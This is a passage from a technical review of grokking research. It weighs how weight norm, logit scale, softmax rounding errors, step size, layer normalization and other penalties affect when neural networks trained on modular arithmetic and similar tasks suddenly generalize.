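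The effect of a temperature also depends on whether the norm is free to change. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, multiplied a transformer's output by a constant and trained it with AdamW without clamping the norm. At a fixed learning rate, networks with smaller constants grokked later, whereas Truong's clamped networks grokked sooner when he shrank the logits. A network whose norm isn't clamped can make up for a small constant by growing its weights, which may explain the difference. Singh and colleagues also tried dividing the learning rate by the square of the constant, a correction that earlier work had used with squared error and plain gradient descent, and networks with larger constants then grokked later. The correction doesn't suit AdamW, so these results mix the effects of the constant and the learning rate.

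Hampton and colleagues trained a transformer whose logits can't grow, because each is a constant times the cosine of the angle between a hidden vector and a row of output weights. Grokking times were similar for constants from 1 to 10. This is probably consistent with Truong's result, because the logit scale may matter only close to saturation, where the softmax puts nearly all the probability on one answer and the gradient nearly vanishes. With 113 possible answers and a constant of 10, a network whose correct cosine is 1 and whose other cosines are 0 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.995, which is still some way from saturation.

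### Rounding errors in the softmax

If the logits grow large enough, rounding errors stop training, as they did in the MNIST runs without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues named this failure softmax collapse. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) illustrates it with the logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is correct.

Standard software first subtracts the largest logit, which leaves 0, −18 and −18. The exponentials are 1, e^(−18) and e^(−18), and the last two sum to about 0.00000003. At the usual precision, adding this to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss is 0 instead of 0.00000003, and the gradient on the correct logit is also 0. The gradients on the two wrong logits stay nonzero because the computer never adds them to 1, so the optimizer keeps lowering the wrong logits but no longer raises the correct one.

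The limit is a gap of about 16.6 between the correct logit and the logarithm of the sum of the other exponentials. With about 16 significant digits, the limit is 36.7, and in the 16-bit format bfloat16 it is 5.5.

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When they trained it on 40% of the addition table, it never did better than chance on the test pairs. With more training data, test accuracy rose until softmax collapse began, and it rose for longer when the softmax used more digits. They also cut off the gradient for the correct answers at epoch 6,000 in a network that was generalizing normally. Learning stopped similarly, which supports their claim that the missing gradient is the cause.

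Their remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

StableMax converts the logits 9, −9 and −9 to 10, 0.1 and 0.1 before normalizing them, so the correct answer has a probability of 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. Networks trained with StableMax generalized without weight decay on three standard grokking tasks, and their weight norms rose substantially as they generalized.

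Besides changing the rounding, StableMax makes the loss fall much more slowly as the logits grow, so the network is effectively minimizing a different function. This hurt performance on ordinary tasks, lowering accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection from 69.3% to 65.9%.

Barron and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the usual loss and computing it accurately. Their version computes the gradient on the correct logit as minus the sum of the other gradients, which avoids adding a tiny number to 1. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the network trained with the standard loss reached 61% test accuracy, hit the rounding limit near step 1,250 and fell to 23%, while the one trained with the corrected loss continued to 85%. With weight decay at λ = 1 on addition modulo 31, networks trained with the corrected loss grokked faster for all five seeds and reached 100% test accuracy,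 compared with an average of 94% for the standard loss.

They trace the sudden drop to Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its past size. While the gradients are close to zero, this average shrinks. When an example falls back below the rounding limit, its gradient returns, and Adam divides it by the now very small average and takes a very large step.

Rounding can't explain Truong's temperature result, because no training examples had collapsed in his networks at ρ = 1.15. The norm therefore delays grokking well before the softmax collapses.

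At ρ = 1.25, rounding seems to have made grokking come earlier, the reverse of what Barron and colleagues found. The large steps might explain this too. A clamp stops these steps from enlarging the weights, so they can only change the weights' direction, which has to change for the network to generalize. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Updates that only enlarge the logits

After memorization, a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy just by enlarging its logits. A ReLU network without biases can do this by scaling up its weights without changing their direction, which Prieto and colleagues call naïve loss minimization. They found that updates after memorization pointed largely in the direction of the current weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 for output layers.

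Their optimizer, ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad"), removes this part of the gradient. If θ stands for the weights and g for the gradient, it uses

g⊥ = g − ((θ · g)/(θ · θ)) θ

For example, suppose the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (1, 0). Then θ · g is 3 and θ · θ is 25, so ⊥Grad subtracts 0.12 × (3, 4) and leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to the weights.

Without weight decay, networks trained with ⊥Grad reached 100% training and test accuracy at almost the same time. These networks were a transformer trained on subtraction and a simpler network trained on addition, both modulo 113. The version of ⊥Grad based on plain gradient descent reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On addition, ⊥Grad was also faster than AdamW with the best weight decay tried.

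⊥Grad takes steps at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem each step slightly increases their norm. When it was used with plain gradient descent, the delay disappeared even though the norm could not fall. This counts against the claim that the norm has to shrink, but it doesn't show that the logits matter and the norm doesn't, because ⊥Grad also prevents most of the norm's growth during memorization, much like a clamp at the initial norm. Liu and colleagues' clamp at a low norm nearly removed the delay too. A more specific test added a penalty on the size of the logits to the loss. Networks trained with this penalty and no weight decay also generalized.

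Prieto and colleagues also tried a temperature, but dividing the logits by 100,000 only postponed the collapse, probably because the logits could keep growing. Truong's clamp limits that growth, which is why a modest temperature had a lasting effect in his networks.

These results suggest why large logits might slow learning before any rounding occurs. Truong attributes the delay to saturation, but small gradients alone shouldn't slow Adam much, because it rescales them. If every gradient becomes 100 times smaller, Adam's steps stay nearly the same size until the gradients approach ε, a small constant in its formula (10⁻⁸ by default). However, if a larger share of each update only lengthens the weights, the clamp undoes that share and the weights change direction more slowly. Measuring how much the weights of clamped networks change direction per step at different temperatures would test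 this, but Truong doesn't report that measurement.

### The size of a step relative to the weights

The effective learning rate is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. A step of length 0.5 at right angles to weights with norm 50 turns them by about 0.6°, and the same step turns weights with norm 100 by half as much. For Adam, whose steps don't depend much on the size of the gradient, the effective learning rate is roughly the learning rate η divided by the norm. If the network's output doesn't depend on the norm, the effective learning rate for plain gradient descent is η divided by the squared norm, because doubling the weights also halves the gradient, so each step turns them a quarter as far.

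Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that this ratio of update size to weight norm, and not the norm on its own, is responsible for grokking. A network has to change its internal features to generalize, and updates that are small relative to the weights hardly change them. They model the gradient as random noise and calculate that each step switches off about 3% of active ReLU units when a typical update is a tenth of the size of the unit's input, and about 0.8% when it is a fortieth.

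They tested the idea on a small transformer without layer normalization, trained with Adam for a million steps on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117. They swept the learning rate and weight decay twice, once with the norm free to change and once with the weights periodically rescaled to their initial norm. The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently across seeds, while the networks with a free norm needed strong weight decay to do so. When the norm was free, the learning rate had a stronger effect than the weight decay, and a higher value of one could make up for a lower value of the other.

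Rescaling to the initial norm keeps the relative step size large, but it also keeps the norm and the logits from growing. The faster generalization of the rescaled networks could therefore be explained by the norm, the logits or the step size. The learning-rate sweep at a fixed norm is a more specific test because it changes only the step size.

Lyle and colleagues also raised the learning rate partway through training, this time in a rescaled transformer with layer normalization. They first trained it at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps. The network generalized when they then raised the rate to 0.01, but not when they raised it to 0.001, which hardly changed its internal features. The norm was the same throughout, so in this setting the step size determined whether the network generalized within the run.

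### Which matters more, the norm or the learning rate?

In Truong and colleagues' clamp experiment, varying the clamped weight norm changed the grokking time 19-fold, while varying the learning rate changed it about twofold. They present this as an answer to Lyle and colleagues.

The comparison rules out relative step size as the main explanation of the clamp results. Raising the held norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times its critical value makes each Adam step about 35% smaller relative to the weights. Judging by the effect of the learning rate in the same table, this should lengthen the time to grokking by at most a factor of 1.3. The temperature runs suggest that most of the remaining factor of about 15 comes from the logits.

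Truong and colleagues' result doesn't show that the effective learning rate is unimportant. All of their learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.008, were high enough for grokking at every norm they tried. Lyle and colleagues included rates too low for grokking, where raising the rate can determine whether a network generalizes. The step size could easily matter a great deal below some level and only a little above it.

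In a network without normalization, the weight norm sets the size of the logits, and this effect can outweigh its effect on the step size. In a fully normalized network, the weights can grow without changing the output, so the norm can affect only the relative step size. Lyle and colleagues' formula for the effective learning rate is exact only for fully normalized networks. Their main sweep used a network without normalization, so the logits may have contributed to their result.

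### Why layer normalization weakens the norm's effect

Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean from each entry, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset. Before the gain and offset, both (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so making all the weights that produce the vector ten times larger changes nothing after the normalization. Weight decay still affects these weights, mainly because each step changes their direction more when they are smaller.

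In Truong and colleagues' one-layer transformer with layer normalization, the total norm at generalization varied by about 15–17% as they changed the share of the table used for training, compared with 1–2% in their simpler network. Only the norm of the unembedding, the output matrix that turns the last hidden vector into logits, was stable, varying by 3–5%. The unembedding comes after the final normalization, so its size still affects the logits.

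Clamping the unembedding did not bring back the exponential delay, as it should have if the logits are what matter. Holding its norm above the value at generalization lengthened grokking by at most a factor of two, and clamping weights before the normalization had a similar effect. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the way a transformer adds signals from several layers. The learned gain may also contribute, because it sits directly before the unembedding and is not clamped, so the network could restore its logits by adjusting the gain. The exponential delay returned only when Truong and colleagues removed layer normalization.

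The position of layer normalization also affects how quickly a network generalizes. Singh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with layer normalization at different points. Networks generalized fastest when the input to the MLP, the fully connected layers after attention, was normalized. Networks that normalized only the inputs to attention generalized slightly faster than those with no normalization. All of these networks learned the same kind of periodic solution.

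One experiment tested why the MLP's input matters by scaling that input to length 1 in a transformer without normalization and measuring the training loss. This loss rose while the network was memorizing and fell as it generalized, so the memorized solution depended more on the size of the hidden vectors than the generalizing solution did. Normalization removes information about size, which makes this way of memorizing harder.

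Singh and colleagues found that normalizing only the inputs to attention's queries and keys kept the network from generalizing within 10,000 epochs. Attention compares these two sets of vectors to decide how much weight to give each input number. Attention became too concentrated, and the network has to attend to both numbers to add them.

Lyle and colleagues saw a similar failure in transformers with layer normalization, which didn't generalize at all when they rescaled the weights to their initial norm. They explain that the normalization made the inputs to attention much larger than usual, which concentrated the attention, and that the rescaling stopped the network from shrinking its query and key weights to compensate. Applying weight decay to the gains of the normalization layers solved the problem. A fixed norm can thus block generalization for a reason unrelated to how much the network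 has memorized.

Scale may not explain everything that layer normalization does. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) studied how many independent components the embedding uses, a number that usually falls as a network generalizes. In a transformer with layer normalization, it fell only after generalization. Normalizing only the embedding's output, without the other parts of layer normalization, did not cause this delay. By criteria set in advance, the paper therefore rejected the explanation that normalization makes the embedding's size irrelevant and so lets the network answer correctly before the embedding becomes simpler.

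## Generalization without a falling norm, and a falling norm without generalization

Networks whose weight norm is clamped can still generalize, so generalization doesn't require a falling norm. In other experiments, networks generalize while the norm rises, the norm falls without generalization, or networks with matched norms generalize at different times. Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appears, usually because the network had no long delay before generalizing or because something besides the norm also changed.

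### Generalizing while the norm rises

According to *When Data Falls Short*, neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking. Student models learned modular addition and subtraction by distillation, at a learning rate of 0.001 and with a loss that combined the distillation term with a StableMax version of cross-entropy. When trained using Adam without weight decay, they generalized even though their weight norm ended above its initial value.

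This is good evidence that generalizing solutions don't need a small norm. It is weaker evidence about what ends the delay, because every network reported to have a rising norm learned from a teacher that had already grokked. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the training answers alone, and the students generalized quickly, so there was no long plateau for a falling norm to end. When trained without a teacher on 30% of the pairs, the network with weight decay grokked, but the one without weight decay did not generalize within 15,000 steps. StableMax also makes a rising norm more likely, because the loss keeps falling noticeably as the logits grow.

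Sparse parity is another case where the norm rises but there is no delay. In their first-passage study, Truong and colleagues trained transformers with AdamW on strings of 20 bits, three of which determined the answer. The squared norm was higher after generalization than at memorization in all three runs, but training and test accuracy both reached 99% within 100 steps. They count this in favor of their theory, which predicts a delay only if the norm is higher at memorization. They describe it as a consistency check, since three runs of one version of the task can't rule out a delay in other versions. Chou and colleagues observed grokking with 40 bits, three of which determined the answer.

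Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, give a cleaner counterexample, because their networks memorized long before they generalized. They trained a network with an embedding and one hidden ReLU layer on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, and tried two alternatives to the usual penalty on the squared norm. One was an ℓ1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the other was a nuclear-norm penalty, which penalizes the sum of a matrix's singular values and so favors matrices built from a few independent components.

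The network grokked with all three penalties, and with each one a weaker penalty made the delay longer. With the ℓ1 penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose even as the network generalized. The ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values, can fall while the ordinary norm rises. For example, replacing four weights of 1 with a single weight of 3 lowers the ℓ1 norm from 4 to 3 but raises the ordinary norm from 2 to 3.

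A defender of the weight-norm explanation could reasonably reply that some measure of the weights' size other than the usual one still fell. But this changes the theory. The explanation becomes that a penalty slowly moves the network toward whatever kind of solution the penalty favors, and that the network groks if this kind of solution generalizes.

Networks can also grok with no penalty. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) studied a two-layer network that learns a polynomial by plain gradient descent. As Chou and colleagues summarize it, the network first fits the data with nearly fixed features and generalizes once it starts to learn new ones. The delay depends on how well the initial features suit the task and on a constant that multiplies the output and controls how quickly the features change. Chou and colleagues point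 out that a large constant is mathematically equivalent to large initial weights. Large initial weights therefore cause a delay in this account, as they do in Liu and colleagues', but the delay can end without the norm falling.

Chou and colleagues found that the features improve gradually well before test accuracy rises, and so dispute the idea that they stay fixed until then. They attribute the delay in generalization partly to the last layer. Before generalization, the features matched the answers much better on training examples than on test examples, so updates to the last layer favored the training data. This gap was widest around when training accuracy reached 100%, and it closed as the network generalized. It was much smaller in comparison networks that didn't grok.

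Liu and colleagues argued that grokking requires non-zero weight decay. A network that Lyu and colleagues trained without it is a counterexample, though its test accuracy rose only gradually and over an astronomically long training time. Prieto and colleagues used StableMax or ⊥Grad to train networks that generalized far sooner, also without weight decay. Weight decay may therefore be close to essential in practice under plain gradient descent with cross-entropy, but not in general.

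### Shrinking toward the wrong solution

A falling norm helps only if solutions with small norms generalize. Notsawo and colleagues study two problems where they don't. The first is sparse recovery, in which the model has to find a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a limited set of measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the numbers, with known coefficients. The model has one weight for each unknown number and learns by gradient descent on the squared error.

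Suppose the list has only two numbers, 2 and 0, and that the single measurement is twice the first number plus the second, which equals 4. Many pairs fit this measurement. If the model memorizes it with the pair 0 and 4, then a weak penalty moves it along the line of pairs that fit:

| Solution | Weights | Ordinary norm | Sum of absolute values | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorized | 0 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
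| After weight decay | 1.6 and 0.8 | 1.79 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| After an ℓ1 penalty | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The test error is the squared distance from the correct numbers. Weight decay more than halves the norm and greatly reduces the test error, but the error never reaches zero because the correct solution has a larger norm.

Notsawo and colleagues report the same pattern in the full problem. With weight decay alone, the error on new data falls abruptly, but the model does not recover the correct list. This happens regardless of the initialization scale, so starting with large weights, as Liu and colleagues did, doesn't help. With an ℓ1 penalty, the model first fits the measurements and recovers the list much later.

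Another task is to fill in a low-rank table from some of its entries. If the model has one weight for each entry, weight decay sets all the unseen entries to zero. The norm falls, but the model does not generalize to the unseen entries. A nuclear-norm penalty works because it favors low-rank tables.

These failures depend on how the model represents its solution. In Lyu and colleagues' diagonal linear network, for example, each number comes from a pair of weights, and ordinary weight decay on those weights acts as an ℓ1 penalty on the numbers. In such a model, weight decay would lead to 2 and 0 in the example above. Notsawo and colleagues also found that adding layers can make a separate penalty unnecessary, because gradient descent in a deeper model already tends toward sparse or low-rank solutions.

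Weight decay can thus have different effects on two models that compute the same functions. The failures in one-layer models show that a falling norm isn't enough for generalization, and that one also has to know which solutions have a small norm in a given network. They don't show that weight decay fails in most grokking experiments, which use networks with several layers.

Notsawo and colleagues also prove a general result about the length of the delay for any suitable penalty of strength μ. If the penalty is weak enough and the training loss is well behaved near the starting point, the network first fits its training data while staying close to where it started. It then takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ημ) to bring the penalty close to its smallest value among solutions that fit the data.

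In the modular addition experiments, the delay grew as ημ shrank for every penalty, which agrees with the result. So the 1/(ηλ) relation, the best-supported part of Liu and colleagues' formula, isn't specific to the ordinary weight norm. Any weak penalty that slowly leads to a generalizing solution should produce a similar relation.

### Matched norms, different delays

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests the role of the norm in another way. The experiment gives two groups of networks the same norm while changing how the networks represent their inputs, then checks whether both groups generalize at the same time.

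The normalized spectral entropy was computed from the 128 numbers that a one-layer transformer passes to its output layer for each example. It measures how evenly the variation between examples is spread over different directions, from 0 if the variation lies along a single direction to 1 if it is equal in all 128. A value of 0.61 corresponds to variation spread evenly over about 19 directions.

The networks learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the table, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. In ten runs, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61, and the networks generalized at step 14,360 on average. The weight norm rose during memorization and then leveled off, so these networks grokked without a falling norm.

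This is hard to reconcile with the first-passage study, in which the same group trained the same kind of transformer on the same task, with the same learning rate and weight decay, and found that the norm fell exponentially during the delay. The two studies may differ in the amount of training data or the size of the initial weights. The norm will tend to rise if it starts below the level at which weight decay and the gradient balance, and it will fall if it is above that level at the start or when the network memorizes the training data. Until someone tests this explanation, neither pattern can be considered typical for the task.

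To test whether the entropy matters, Truong and colleagues blended the representation of every example with 10% of another example's at each step, which kept the entropy from falling as usual. This delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps, to step 19,420. Blending might also have changed the norm, so in 30 further runs they kept the blending and rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the unaltered networks. Of these runs, 28 generalized, at step 22,664 on average, about 8,300 steps later than the unaltered networks.

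Two groups of networks with the same norm throughout training generalized at very different times. This is strong evidence that the total norm alone doesn't determine the timing, but weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that falling entropy is the main cause. Blending also makes the task harder, since the network has to give the right answer from a representation that partly belongs to another example, and this could slow learning regardless of entropy. If the norm played no part, rescaling should have left the delay at about 5,000 steps, but the delay grew by another 3,200. The norm may have mattered too, although the rescaled runs used more seeds, so part of the difference could be chance.

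Truong and colleagues also tried to predict how many steps remained before a network generalized. The distance between the current entropy and its usual value at generalization explained about 51% of the variance, and the norm explained about 7%. The norm must be a poor predictor once it has leveled off, though it could still affect how long the whole process takes. Entropy isn't enough to explain grokking either, because it also fell in simpler networks without attention that did not generalize.

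### A faint true feature among noise

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a model in which the norm rises as the network generalizes and weight decay lengthens the delay. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, a true feature equal to εy, and d random noise features with variance 1 that are unrelated to the label. The sign of the true feature always gives the label, but ε is small. At ε = 0.01, the true feature is about a hundred times smaller than a typical noise feature.

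The model multiplies the true feature by the product of two weights, u and v, and gives each noise feature a single weight. For this model only, let w be the list of noise weights, ‖w‖ its norm, and θ the number εuv. For noise features z, the output is

output = θy + w · z

The model is right when the output has the same sign as y. On a new example, the noise term is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w‖, so

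test accuracy = Φ(θ/‖w‖)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than x. If θ and ‖w‖ are both 1, test accuracy is 84%. Reaching 95% requires θ to be at least 1.64 times ‖w‖.

The model learns by gradient flow on the squared error. It can use the noise features to memorize because some of them match the training labels by chance. With n = 400 training examples and d = 360 noise features, the noise weights quickly reach a norm of about 3 and fit all but a tenth of the labels' sum of squares. By a rough calculation, training accuracy is then 99.9%, but test accuracy is still about 50% because θ has barely changed.

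The remaining training error then slowly increases θ. Let s = 1 − d/n be the share of the squared labels that the noise features can't fit, which is 0.1 in this example. Gning and Dohmatob show that θ approximately follows

dθ/dt = 2εs × θ × (1 − θ − β), where β = λ/(εs)

The growth is proportional to θ because the gradient on u is proportional to v, and the gradient on v to u, so it starts slowly and then speeds up. As the true feature accounts for more of the labels, less is left for the noise weights to fit, so ‖w‖ shrinks as 3(1 − θ). Without weight decay (λ = 0), β is 0 and the model groks, with θ approaching 1, ‖w‖ approaching 0, and test accuracy approaching 100%.

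Solving the equation gives the time to reach any chosen test accuracy. If θ starts at θ₀ and has to reach δ, the time is

t = 1/(2εs(1 − β)) × ln[(1 − θ₀ − β)δ / (θ₀(1 − β − δ))]

For 95% accuracy in this example, δ is 0.83. The table uses ε = 0.01 and θ₀ = 0.01:

| λ | Final θ | Final ‖w‖ | Final test accuracy | Time to 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 99.9% | 3,900 |
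| 0.00015 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 97% | 4,800 |
| 0.0002 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 91% | never |
| 0.001 | 0 | 3 | 50% | never |

The formulas are exact only in the limit of many examples and a very faint feature, but they agreed well with simulations at this size. As predicted, the model never reached 95% at ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001. At ε = 0.1 it reached 95% at every weight decay shown, because the model can learn a stronger feature despite more decay.

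Weight decay is harmful here because the generalizing solution has large weights. At ε = 0.01, the product uv has to be 100 for θ to reach 1, so u and v must each be about 10. With the starting values in the table, the norm of all the weights is about 3.3 after memorization and about 12.9 when test accuracy reaches 95%. The memorizing solution therefore has a smaller norm than the generalizing one, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues assume.

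Larger starting weights also shorten the delay here, the opposite of their effect on MNIST. With no weight decay, the time to 95% is about 1,900 for θ₀ = 0.1, 3,100 for θ₀ = 0.01 and 4,250 for θ₀ = 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in θ₀ adds roughly the same amount, and the simulations showed the same logarithmic dependence. Tripling all the initial weights would multiply θ₀ by nine and shorten the delay by about 1,100, since the noise weights soon stop depending on their initial values.

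The noise weights do the memorizing, and their norm falls from about 3 to 0.5 by the time test accuracy reaches 95%. The total norm rises because the weights on the true feature grow. One could therefore argue that the relevant part of the norm does fall, and the same might be true of other networks that generalize while their total norm rises. But the noise weights shrink in this model because the true feature replaces them in fitting the training data, which happens without any weight decay. The argument is also hard to test in a real network, where the same weights can contribute to both memorization and generalization. Testing it requires naming the relevant weights in advance, as Liu and colleagues did when they used the norm of the decoder alone.

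The model groks only because the noise features can't fit the training labels perfectly. When there are more noise features than examples, they can fit the labels, which leaves no training error to increase θ. Weight decay then shrinks θ to zero, and test accuracy ends at 50%. Most networks that grok arithmetic are large enough to fit their training data completely, so a different force may act on them during the delay. The model also receives the true feature as an input, whereas a network that learns modular addition has to discover its features. Gning and Dohmatob call feature discovery the natural next step.

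Just below the point where the noise features can fit all the training data, the model generalizes clearly later than it learns the true feature. With 395 noise features instead of 360, ε = 0.01, θ₀ = 0.01 and no weight decay, the formula predicts that θ reaches 0.5 at a time of about 18,400, but test accuracy doesn't reach 95% until about 29,100. The noise weights are larger here, so θ has to get much closer to 1 before they stop interfering. By the paper's criterion, a weight decay of just 0.00001 would keep test accuracy below 95%.

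The delay before generalization can be long because the true feature is faint, because its weights start small, or because the noise features fit the training data almost perfectly. All three can produce similar accuracy curves, so Gning and Dohmatob warn against inferring a mechanism from the curves. Lyu and colleagues likewise note that their own theory is not the only explanation, since label noise can also cause grokking by moving the network toward flatter solutions.

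Changing the weight decay is a better way to tell these mechanisms apart. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, stronger decay lengthens the delay, and if the decay is strong enough, the model no longer generalizes. In the transformers of the norm-separation experiments, raising the weight decay λ from 0.1 to 1 shortened the delay about twelvefold. The model is a valid counterexample to the claim that grokking needs weight decay or a falling total norm, but it probably doesn't describe what ended the delay in those transformers.
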